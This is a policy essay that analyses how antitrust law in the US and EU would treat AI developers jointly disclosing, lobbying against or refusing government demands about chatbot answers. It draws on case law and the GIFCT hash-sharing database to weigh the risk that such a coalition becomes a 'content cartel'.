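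A September 2026 lawsuit shows how little a plaintiff may need to sue. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued all four companies, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

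The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs, so an open letter from staff can become evidence against their employers. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to all the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

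The suit may fail because four executives who praise the same essay have not clearly agreed with one another to do anything. But the companies still have to pay lawyers to answer it, and the next developer that wants to announce a position on government demands will consider how a plaintiff could quote the announcement.

An AI developer that announces "We will not change answers about politicians at an official's request" is describing its own policy, but if it says "We will refuse if Google does," it is inviting Google to make a deal. The FTC treats some invitations like this as unlawful even if nobody accepts them. In 2006 Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, settled FTC charges that its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two companies could end a price war.

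A conditional promise is legally riskier than an unconditional one, though it might seem the natural way for developers to build confidence in one another. An unconditional promise can also be believable, as in the earlier example of five developers, unless the government offers a valuable reward for complying.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts use two tests for agreements between competitors. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output without considering any benefits. For most other agreements, they apply the rule of reason and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Plaintiffs have a much harder time under the rule of reason because they usually have to define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition there.

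Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these tests to an agreement to stop developing dangerous models. A court might treat the labs' promise not to produce something as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. The risk rises with the strength of the commitment. A lab that pauses voluntarily has made no agreement, while a formal pact with notification, verification and penalties carries the most risk, since the provisions that make it work also prove that the labs agreed.

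A coalition against government demands has the same problem. It would probably need penalties to keep a member from leaving if a government offered it a lucrative contract, but a written penalty clause would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. Omitting the clause would reduce the legal risk but make the coalition more likely to fall apart.

A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can fall under either test. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court mostly confined the per se rule to boycotts that put a competitor at a disadvantage and are carried out by firms that have market power or control something competitors need. Developers who refused to supply a government agency would be withholding a product from a customer, not shutting out a competitor, so a court might use the rule of reason.

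Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to count a good cause in an agreement's favor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and the engineers could not justify their agreement by claiming that competition was harmful in their industry. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, cites the case to argue that enforcers should not weigh other social benefits against lost competition. A judge who took that view would give no weight to a coalition's claim that it was protecting free speech.

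*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a closer precedent for developers refusing a customer. Dental insurers wanted X-rays to check claims. The dentists agreed to withhold them, saying that insurers would use them to make bad decisions about patients' care. The Court did not apply the per se rule but still condemned the agreement, because it denied customers something they wanted and might have obtained from a dentist acting alone. If a federal agency wants a model that expresses no views on systemic racism, and five developers agree not to sell it one, the agency can make the same complaint as the insurers.

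### Lobbying together

Competitors have far more freedom when they act together to ask a government for something. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, partly through groups that only appeared independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to influence legislation, even when the companies want to harm their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive officials, and a 1972 decision extended it to lawsuits.

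This petitioning immunity covers much of what developers might want to do. The four recipients of the Missouri letters could have signed one brief, paid for one company's lawsuit, or campaigned together for a law limiting the attorney general's powers. They could also have filed a joint objection to the FTC's proposed statement on AI outputs, even though the FTC enforces antitrust law.

The immunity doesn't cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company brings only to burden a competitor. *What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a legal handbook's chapter on the doctrine, explains that the immunity also excludes some efforts that ultimately aim to influence a government. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a plastic alternative. State and local governments routinely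 adopted the association's code as law, but the Court denied immunity because the association was private and some of its members had an economic interest in restraining competition.

AI developers could run into the same problem if they wrote a standard for how models should answer political questions, hoping governments would adopt it, and all began following it themselves. They would then have made an agreement about their products, and calling it a proposal to legislators wouldn't necessarily protect them.

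### Refusing together

If developers go beyond lobbying and jointly refuse a government demand, they might argue that the First Amendment protects them because their business is expression. Newspapers tried that argument in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The news agency barred its more than 1,200 member papers from selling news to outsiders and let members make it very hard for local competitors to join. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution guarantees freedom to publish, but "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not". The agency had to change its rules.

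The First Amendment protects some boycotts. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned stores to demand desegregation and equal treatment, including the hiring of black police officers. The merchants sued and won a judgment of more than a million dollars. The Supreme Court reversed it in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), holding that the Constitution protected the nonviolent parts of the campaign. It reasoned that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but no comparable right to prohibit peaceful political activity.

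Missouri lost an antitrust case over a political boycott in 1980. In the late 1970s, the National Organization for Women had persuaded groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri, one of those states, sued over the business its hotels and restaurants had lost. A federal appeals court found that Congress had not intended the Sherman Act to cover a boycott meant to influence legislation.

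An FTC case against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., makes these decisions less encouraging for AI developers. About 100 lawyers there made their living defending poor people, and the city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. In September 1983 they refused to take new cases until the city paid more, and within two weeks it agreed to $35 an hour. The FTC charged them with price-fixing.

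In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn.* (1990), all nine justices held that the First Amendment did not protect the boycott, and six applied the per se rule without asking whether the lawyers had any market power. The majority reasoned that every price-fixing agreement between competitors poses some threat to the free market. It was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that the increase had produced better lawyers for poor defendants, but still held the boycott illegal.

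The Court distinguished both precedents the lawyers relied on. The railroads in *Noerr* had asked the government to restrain trade, whereas the lawyers restrained trade themselves to pressure the government. The Mississippi protesters had sought equal rights and no special advantage for themselves, but the lawyers wanted more money. MTSU's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* likewise describes the boycott as an attempt to increase the lawyers' profits.

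### What a refusal by AI developers resembles

A joint refusal could look like either case, depending largely on whether the official is a customer.

An agreement among four companies to reject the Missouri attorney general's letter would not have been a boycott, because he wasn't buying anything and the companies would have kept selling to everyone in the state. Each company would have given up only the freedom to change its ranking of presidents in response to his complaint. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that the agreement had made any product worse or more expensive.

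The companies could also argue, without relying on free speech, that a pledge not to give in protects competition. Their chatbots compete partly through their answers, and an official who presses all the companies on the same question makes those answers more alike. The pledge lets each company keep the answer it chose. Unlike the engineers' defense, this one treats competition as good. It works only if the pledge is as narrow as the rule proposed earlier for officials' complaints about themselves. Such a pledge probably complies with Section 1, but no court appears to have judged one, so a cautious lawyer would not guarantee that it does.

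The Pentagon, on the other hand, was a customer, and developers competed partly through their willingness to accept its terms, as OpenAI did when Anthropic refused. If they had agreed that none would sign, they would have been competitors jointly refusing to sell until the government changed its terms, as the trial lawyers were. They could reply that they weren't asking for money, and that difference might get them out of the per se rule. But sellers compete on more than price, and the dentists lost even though they hadn't fixed prices.

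Commercial motive therefore matters, and sincerity isn't enough. The Supreme Court looked at what the trial lawyers stood to gain, even though it accepted that the public might benefit. If developers jointly refused to sell until the government dropped the decommissioning costs that its "woke AI" order can impose on vendors, they would be protecting their profits, and the trial lawyers' case would probably govern. If they accepted those costs and refused only to retrain their public models to suit the government, they would have a better claim to the protection that the Mississippi shoppers had.

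Developers' motives for resisting will be mixed, because complying with an output demand also takes engineering time and may drive away users. An enforcer can describe avoiding those burdens as a commercial gain. A court may also find it decisive that the boycotters in Mississippi and the women's groups were citizens withholding their business, while developers are rival sellers.

Unfortunately, the four companies run a legal risk only if they agree with each other to refuse the attorney general's demands. If each had given in separately, nobody would have had an antitrust claim against them, even though their models' answers would have become more alike.

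### Enforcement over viewpoints

Under the theory of viewpoint competition, antitrust law protects rivalry among viewpoints. The theory has become more important since Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2025 the Justice Department (2025) argued in court that it applies to news markets, in a suit that Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines, and others had brought against the Washington Post, the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters. The plaintiffs allege that the news organizations colluded with one another and with the large digital platforms to suppress rival accounts of Covid-19. Although the department's argument is not a ruling, it shows how federal enforcers may view an agreement among chatbot makers.

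The FTC has gone further in advertising. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor IPG on condition that Omnicom not coordinate advertising spending based on publishers' political or ideological content. In spring 2026 the commission settled with three other groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It accused them of using trade associations to set a common "brand safety" floor and denying advertising revenue to sites that fell below it, including for "misinformation". According to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*, the three neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing but accepted a proposed order that would stop the alleged collusion and their use of exclusion lists.

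One of those associations was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers ran and then closed after X sued in 2024, claiming that GARM had organized an illegal advertising boycott. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, finding that X had not shown any harm of the kind antitrust law addresses, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Simpson Thacher (2026), which represented one of the advertisers, quotes her as saying that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors". She did not let X refile because she concluded that "the very nature of the alleged conspiracy does not state an antitrust claim", as quoted by TechSpot.

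The FTC announced its settlement about a month later, over much of the same conduct. The two outcomes can be reconciled because, unlike a government enforcer, a private plaintiff has to prove that it suffered an antitrust injury. X and the FTC also described different victims. X complained that it had lost customers, while Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the agencies had stopped competing with one another in the service they sold to advertisers.

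Ferguson's theory poses a greater risk to AI developers than X's does. Five developers with a common rule for political answers would look much like agencies with a common brand-safety floor, because each would have stopped competing on something its customers care about. But the agencies settled, so no judge has ruled on the theory in their case. The theory also fits a common rule, which makes answers more alike, much better than it fits a pledge to ignore officials' complaints, which lets the makers of Grok and Claude keep them as different as they want.

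The FTC is pressing developers over what their models say by proposing to treat some undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception, and it also polices any agreement they make about how to respond. An investigation would burden developers even if the commission never brought a case, and Ferguson has already described a private standard for misinformation as an attack on "the marketplace of ideas".

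Courts provide some protection against abuse of this power. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters in an inquiry into advertising boycotts. She found that the commission was probably retaliating against the group for its reporting about X. A developer could make the same argument, but it would be much stronger if the developer had only criticized the FTC than if it had signed a pact with its competitors.

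### What AI developers already share

AI developers cooperate on some things. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's publicly released models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the two companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

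Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. The American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale, through accounts that hide who controls them. Because a lab can spread its questions over several services, each company sees only part of the activity. Companies can usefully compare data such as account details, network addresses and scrambled versions of suspicious prompts.

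Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that in-house lawyers can't clear their researchers to call a counterpart at another lab, because whether the call is legal depends so much on the facts. The article also explains why countering distillation is legally harder than detecting it. If one company restricts a new model to trusted customers, a Chinese lab can copy a similar model from a competitor, so the companies would all have to restrict access at once, which could look like an agreement to limit output.

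These companies worried about discussing a common enemy that their own government also wants to stop. They would presumably worry much more about discussing how to refuse that government's demands.

Antitrust law may also be an excuse for not cooperating. The Just Security article, written by people who had advised on a bill to create an antitrust exemption, concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

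Jointly disclosing government demands raises the least antitrust concern. Courts usually judge information exchanges between competitors under the rule of reason, and they are most suspicious when the information concerns current prices or future plans. A list of letters that officials have already sent and answers that companies have already given contains neither. As a further precaution, an outside body could collect the reports and publish them to everyone at once. Developers should avoid private calls about how each company *intends* to answer, even though those conversations would help a coalition most.

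### Guidance and exemptions

Developers currently have little official guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They had apparently issued no replacement by early December. The old guidelines would have been little help anyway, because their "safety zone" covered only collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, and the leading chatbot makers together have far more.

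A company can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department says whether it would object to a proposed plan. The answer often takes months, which is too long if an official has set a three-day deadline. Developers would also have to tell the federal government that they plan to resist its demands. The procedure is better suited to a standing disclosure scheme, which developers could submit for approval before any particular dispute arises.

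A 1993 statute on joint research and production requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can spare them triple damages. As Felstead points out, the statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint withdrawal.

The main proposal for an AI exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would let companies share information about six kinds of risk:

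- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- unauthorized access that creates one of them, or that serves one of the four countries.

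Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce these risks, if they first notified the Justice Department. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for a listed purpose.

None of the six risks concerns government pressure on speech, and the sponsors wrote that the information-sharing provision does not permit boycotting. If the bill passed, two developers could share warnings about a Chinese lab's accounts, but they would gain no new protection for sharing plans to refuse an attorney general. A court might infer from the narrow list that Congress had considered what AI companies should be able to do together and had left out joint resistance to government demands.

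The bill may not pass. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. In October, the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

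Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also opposed a special exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers would find it even harder to win an exemption for resisting government demands, since the government itself would have to grant it.

### European law

The European Union's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is one in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. In a 2009 case about five Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough to count as one. Fines can reach 10 percent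 of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 101 is more explicit than American law about justifications. Companies can defend a restriction if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A pledge to keep political answers independent of officials might meet the last three conditions, but developers would have to explain how it promotes progress.

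The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more promising, because they exempt agreements whose sole aim is to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in binding international treaties. The exemption appears in the chapter on sustainability, which the Commission defines broadly enough to include respect for human rights. Developers could cite the right to receive information in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That argument would probably fail, because the Covenant binds governments and leaves much to judgment, whereas the Commission had in mind rules like the ban on child labor. Still, the exemption is the closest any major competition authority has come to accepting that rivals may act together to uphold human rights.

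The Commission is unlikely to be lenient with AI companies at the moment. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same report, a senior American official says that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Like the FTC, the Commission has two roles, enforcing both Article 101 and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

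### The risk of each form of coordination

The table shows the estimated risk under American law. It splits the two strongest forms of coordination because the risk depends on who makes the demand and what the companies withhold. For a joint withdrawal, the risk also depends on where the customers are. A 1982 statute keeps most harm to foreign customers outside the Sherman Act, so leaving Turkey together would be less legally risky in American courts than jointly refusing to supply the Pentagon, though Turkey has its own competition law.

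| Form of coordination | Likely risk | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disclosure | Low | Past demands and past answers reveal little that matters to competition. The risk rises if companies privately exchange future plans. |
| Joint petitioning | Very low | Petitioning immunity covers lobbying, briefs and lawsuits unless they are a sham. |
| Public statements of position | Low if unconditional, moderate if each depends on the others | A company may announce its own policy, but plaintiffs can present a series of matching statements as an agreement. |
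| Agreement to refuse an official who isn't a customer | Moderate | There is an agreement, but nobody loses a product, and the companies can argue that they are keeping their answers independent. No court appears to have ruled on one. |
| Agreement to refuse a government customer's terms | High | The trial lawyers and the dentists both lost. A political aim might avoid the per se rule but may not save the agreement. |
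| Joint withdrawal from an American customer or market | Very high | A court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. |
| Common output rule | High | Developers would stop competing over their answers, much as the FTC said advertising agencies had stopped competing over where to place advertisements. |

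## The danger of joint control over speech

A shared rule on what models say would be risky for developers under antitrust law. Even a legal one could harm users, because a few companies would together decide what most chatbots say. Premise 7 is that developers can resist governments together without acquiring that kind of power. For ten years, social media companies have cooperated on removing terrorist material, which shows how a joint arrangement can grow.

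### Content cartels

In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) calls this danger a "content cartel", an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove content or people from their services without adequate oversight. Unlike ordinary cartels, which operate in secret, these companies announce their cooperation and often win praise for it.

One of Douek's worries is that alternatives disappear when platforms act together. When Facebook left up a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi look drunk and YouTube took it down, the public could compare the two decisions and argue about them. But when Apple dropped the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, other platforms quickly followed, and users could easily have assumed that each company had reached the same conclusion independently.

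A shared system also makes it harder to find out who made a decision, and it spreads mistakes, even with the kind of material that people agree about most. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which lists child-abuse images for British internet providers to block, listed the cover of an album by the band Scorpions. Providers blocked the Wikipedia page that showed it, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia at all.

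Douek supports some cooperation. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran from Poland, became popular with supporters of ISIS, and he considered removing everything in Arabic. Shared tools gave him a less drastic option. She also thinks an established joint process could help small platforms resist jawboning, though this is hard to check because officials usually apply the pressure in private. She would let companies cooperate on illegal, well-defined material that they need technology to find. When material is legal and disputed, and no shared tool is needed, she thinks each company should decide openly and alone. A chatbot's opinion of a president clearly belongs in the second group.

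### The shared database of terrorist material

Douek's main example is a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members. Anthropic joined in 2025, and X, formerly Twitter, left. The database holds digital fingerprints, called hashes, and works like this:

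1. A member finds an image, video or document on its service that it considers terrorist or violent extremist.
2. It computes a hash, a number derived from the file. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others, as GIFCT explains, also catch files that look similar.
3. If the material fits GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the hash with labels describing it. The file itself stays with the member.
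4. Other members compare what their users upload with the database.
5. A member that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the file.

The last step is an important protection, because adding a hash doesn't remove anything from another company's service. How much independent judgment members use is less clear. Douek doubts that small companies have time to check each match. But for *Human Rights Assessment*, a review that GIFCT commissioned, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) heard from people who knew such companies that many lack the technology to remove files automatically and have to look at each one.

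It is hard for anyone outside the membership to contest a hash. Suppose a journalist uploads a clip of an attack as part of a news report, and Vimeo removes it because it matches a hash that YouTube contributed. The journalist can appeal to Vimeo and win, but the hash stays in the database and may lead Dropbox to remove the same clip next week. Members can record that they disagree with a hash, but only about 2 percent of hashes have any feedback, and nearly all of it is agreement. In 2021 only the company that had contributed a hash could withdraw it, according to Allison-Hope and colleagues, so it is unclear who could withdraw any mistaken hashes X left behind. Members also delete the original files after a while to comply with privacy law, but they don't have to withdraw the hashes, and nobody can then check whether those hashes were right.

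At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. Most hashes are labeled by type of behavior, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Douek gives "glorification" as an example of something companies should not settle by private consensus.

Governments had a large part in this. In early 2016 technology executives were reluctant to build the database, and one predicted that governments "would all come knocking". After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to legislate if companies did not act "voluntarily". By December the companies had announced the database. After a gunman livestreamed his murders at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, governments demanded more, and the companies expanded GIFCT. WITNESS (2020), a human-rights group, complained that the companies had never published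 an assessment of the database's effects on human rights.

The database's criteria have widened several times. They first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later added attackers' videos, manifestos and links. GIFCT (2021) argued that the database "can and must evolve". Its members have since prepared a nondisclosure agreement for sharing information other than hashes. In the 2025 report, the chair of its advisory committee wrote that narrowing its remit would be an "abrogation of responsibility".

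Each expansion had a decent reason. The original list covered al-Qaeda and ISIS, so mistakes fell mainly on Muslim and Middle Eastern users, as Just Security points out. Adding other kinds of extremism made the database fairer. But deciding what glorifies violence takes judgment, whereas anyone can check whether a group is on a list.

None of this proves that the database does more harm than good. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports one discussion participant's view that refusing to use such tools probably carries greater risks to human rights than using them. The lesson for AI developers is that when a joint body starts with a narrow and popular purpose, people will keep making good arguments for expanding it.

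### Why chatbots raise the stakes

A mistaken hash affects only one picture or video, even if many services remove it. A shared rule for chatbots would affect more speech, because training a model to avoid one question can make it avoid similar ones. Its effects would also be harder to notice, since users never see the answer they would otherwise have got. A handful of developers serve most chatbot users, so few people would come across a different answer elsewhere.

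A common rule would change little if models already gave the same answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

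Comparing models with random guessing probably exaggerates their similarity, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect, and that models may agree partly because the same questions are easy or hard for them.

Exam questions also have right answers, unlike most political ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) instead had every model answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. It compared the answers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers.

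Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, argue that this method overstates how alike models are, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic even when their content differs. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures and at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. On their scale, 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means they differ as much as answers chosen at random from across all the prompts. The models scored 0.91 on overall meaning but only 0.34 on a measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models' answers became less alike on 14 of 21.

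So models often make similar points in different words, and they don't seem to be steadily becoming more alike. But most of the 18 models were open-weight, and none was a leading developer's best. Neither Qiu nor Kim looked specifically at politics, where the Oversight Board found large differences in what models refuse. A common output rule would remove those differences, which matter more if models already resemble one another on other subjects.

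### How a coalition could be captured

A coalition formed to resist government demands could end up helping governments impose them. At present, an official who wants every major chatbot to change an answer has to persuade or threaten each developer. If a coalition's committee decides for all of them, the official can concentrate on the committee. Once it accepts a demand, a member that still wants to refuse loses the other developers' support and can no longer cite the coalition's position as its reason.

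Officials could influence the coalition without threatening anyone. They could let it help write licensing rules, much as Ogilvie says rulers shared monopoly profits with guilds. They could also join it. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, six governments, the European Union and a UN counter-terrorism body sit on its advisory committee. They are a minority there, and the companies on the board make the decisions. Governments also had no power to add hashes when Allison-Hope and colleagues reviewed GIFCT's hash database, but some interviewees feared that companies would feel obliged to include whatever governments suggested.

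Developers could also use the coalition to serve their own interests. In December 2025, state attorneys general sent a letter complaining about chatbots that encourage delusions, and doing what it asked would be expensive. Five developers could call the letter an attack on free expression and jointly refuse. Each would save money without worrying about losing customers to a more careful competitor. The public might applaud, because the coalition would have earned its reputation by defending less selfish causes. This seems more likely than a government capturing the coalition, since the companies would fund it and would benefit whenever it broadened its definition of censorship.

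The Global Network Initiative is older than GIFCT and has not become a censor, which is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't run a shared system for removing content, so an official would gain little by capturing it, and much more by capturing a coalition that controlled what five chatbots say.

### Refusing together and speaking alike

Defenders of joint refusal can reply that an agreement not to obey is different from an agreement on what to say. Suppose Copilot ranks Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, Grok ranks him first and Claude declines to answer. If their developers pledge not to change these answers because an official asked, the answers will still differ, and each developer can change its own for other reasons. If they adopt a common rule against ranking politicians, all three chatbots will decline, and someone reading only the answers could detect this rule, unlike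 the pledge.

This is a good reply, but the pledge does take away a company's freedom to decide that the official has a point. If Microsoft investigates Bailey's complaint and finds that Copilot based its ranking on a single newspaper column, it should be able to fix that. The pledge allows the fix, because Microsoft's reason is the poor sourcing and not Bailey's request, but its competitors can't see its reasons. If they treat every change after a complaint as a betrayal, Microsoft will have to keep a bad answer, and the pledge will have become a rule about content.

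The members could avoid this by allowing the change as long as Microsoft published the letter and explained what it had changed and why. This would weaken the pledge, because a company that wanted to appease an official could invent a reason. But outsiders could test the stated reason. If Copilot's sourcing improved only for questions about Trump, they would have grounds for suspicion.

### Who decides that a demand is political

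The members also have to agree on how to define the demands they will refuse, and that definition can influence what every member's chatbot says, even if it doesn't mention any answers. Suppose an attorney general complains that a chatbot has been agreeing with psychotic users who think the governor is poisoning them. The complaint concerns both the users' health and an official. If a coalition committee rules that the demand is political, all five developers in the coalition may leave the answers unchanged, including one that would have fixed them. If the committee rules that the demand is about safety, a developer that suspects the attorney general of protecting the governor will have to refuse alone.

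The distinction between refusing and speaking therefore fails if a central body interprets the definition, but it holds up much better if the members share a text and each applies it alone. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended something similar for terrorist content. They opposed a single shared definition because they thought writing one was a job for governments and companies in different settings might need different definitions. They favored a "common understanding" that each company could adapt, partly because it would help companies push back against governments' overbroad definitions.

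The wording matters too. A definition based on subject, such as "demands about political content", invites endless argument. The narrow rule proposed earlier depends mostly on who is asking and whom the answer is about:

| Demand | Political by subject? | Covered by the narrow rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri's complaint about the ranking of presidents | Yes | Yes, because the answer concerned the leader of the official's own party |
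| The secretaries of state's request to correct Grok's ballot deadlines | Arguably | No, because anyone could check the error |
| The attorneys general's letter about delusional outputs | Depends on the delusion | Not in general |
| A federal agency's objection to an answer about systemic racism | Yes | No, unless the answer is about the government itself |

As the last row shows, the narrow rule leaves out some of the demands that free-speech advocates dislike most, and each developer would have to decide on its own how to respond to those. An official could also evade the rule by getting a friendly organization to complain instead. The Missouri affair began with a non-profit's test of six chatbots, and if the non-profit had written the letters, the rule would not have applied. Developers will be tempted to close such gaps by adding categories, which is how GIFCT's criteria grew.

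### Terms that would limit the danger

A coalition should therefore make the scope of its agreement hard to widen. The agreement could cover only the demands that fall under the narrow rule, and leave out child safety, hiring, liability and consumer protection. Any widening should require public notice and new consent from every member. The agreement could also expire after two years unless the members renew it, so they have to defend it again once the original crisis has passed.

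The members should publish everything they have agreed to, with no side agreements. GIFCT may need confidentiality to investigate terrorists, but a coalition that claims to defend open debate does not. The statistics members publish also matter. Douek points out that GIFCT's early reports counted hashes added, which rewards adding hashes whether or not they are accurate. Counting refusals would similarly reward refusing demands whether or not they are justified, so members should also report the demands they accepted and the mistakes that officials helped them find.

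Any member should be free to leave immediately and without a penalty, as X left GIFCT. This weakens the coalition, because members could leave it for a valuable government contract. But a penalty strong enough to keep Google in the coalition could also keep it there after the coalition had adopted a bad purpose. Free exit is probably worthwhile, even though it limits the coalition to resisting threats that companies can withstand by publicly stating their positions.

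Outside members of a developer coalition need votes and access to its records. GIFCT's outside experts only advise. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with them, but when it enlarged its board for 2026, the new seats went to two more companies, Discord and Twitch. A coalition of developers should give seats to free-speech groups and to groups that represent users harmed by chatbots, since the latter would be quicker to notice a company using free speech as an excuse to avoid a safety rule. These groups should choose their own representatives. Governments should have no seats.

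Finally, the coalition should not share any rules about what models say, including indirect ones. If five developers used the same instructions for raters, the same filter for political questions or the same test of "neutrality", their models would give similar answers even if the developers had never agreed on any. Developers may have good reasons to share tools that stop models from producing child-abuse images or helping with biological weapons, but a separate organization should handle that work. Otherwise, an official who wanted to suppress a political answer would only have to argue for adding another category to the coalition's existing tools.
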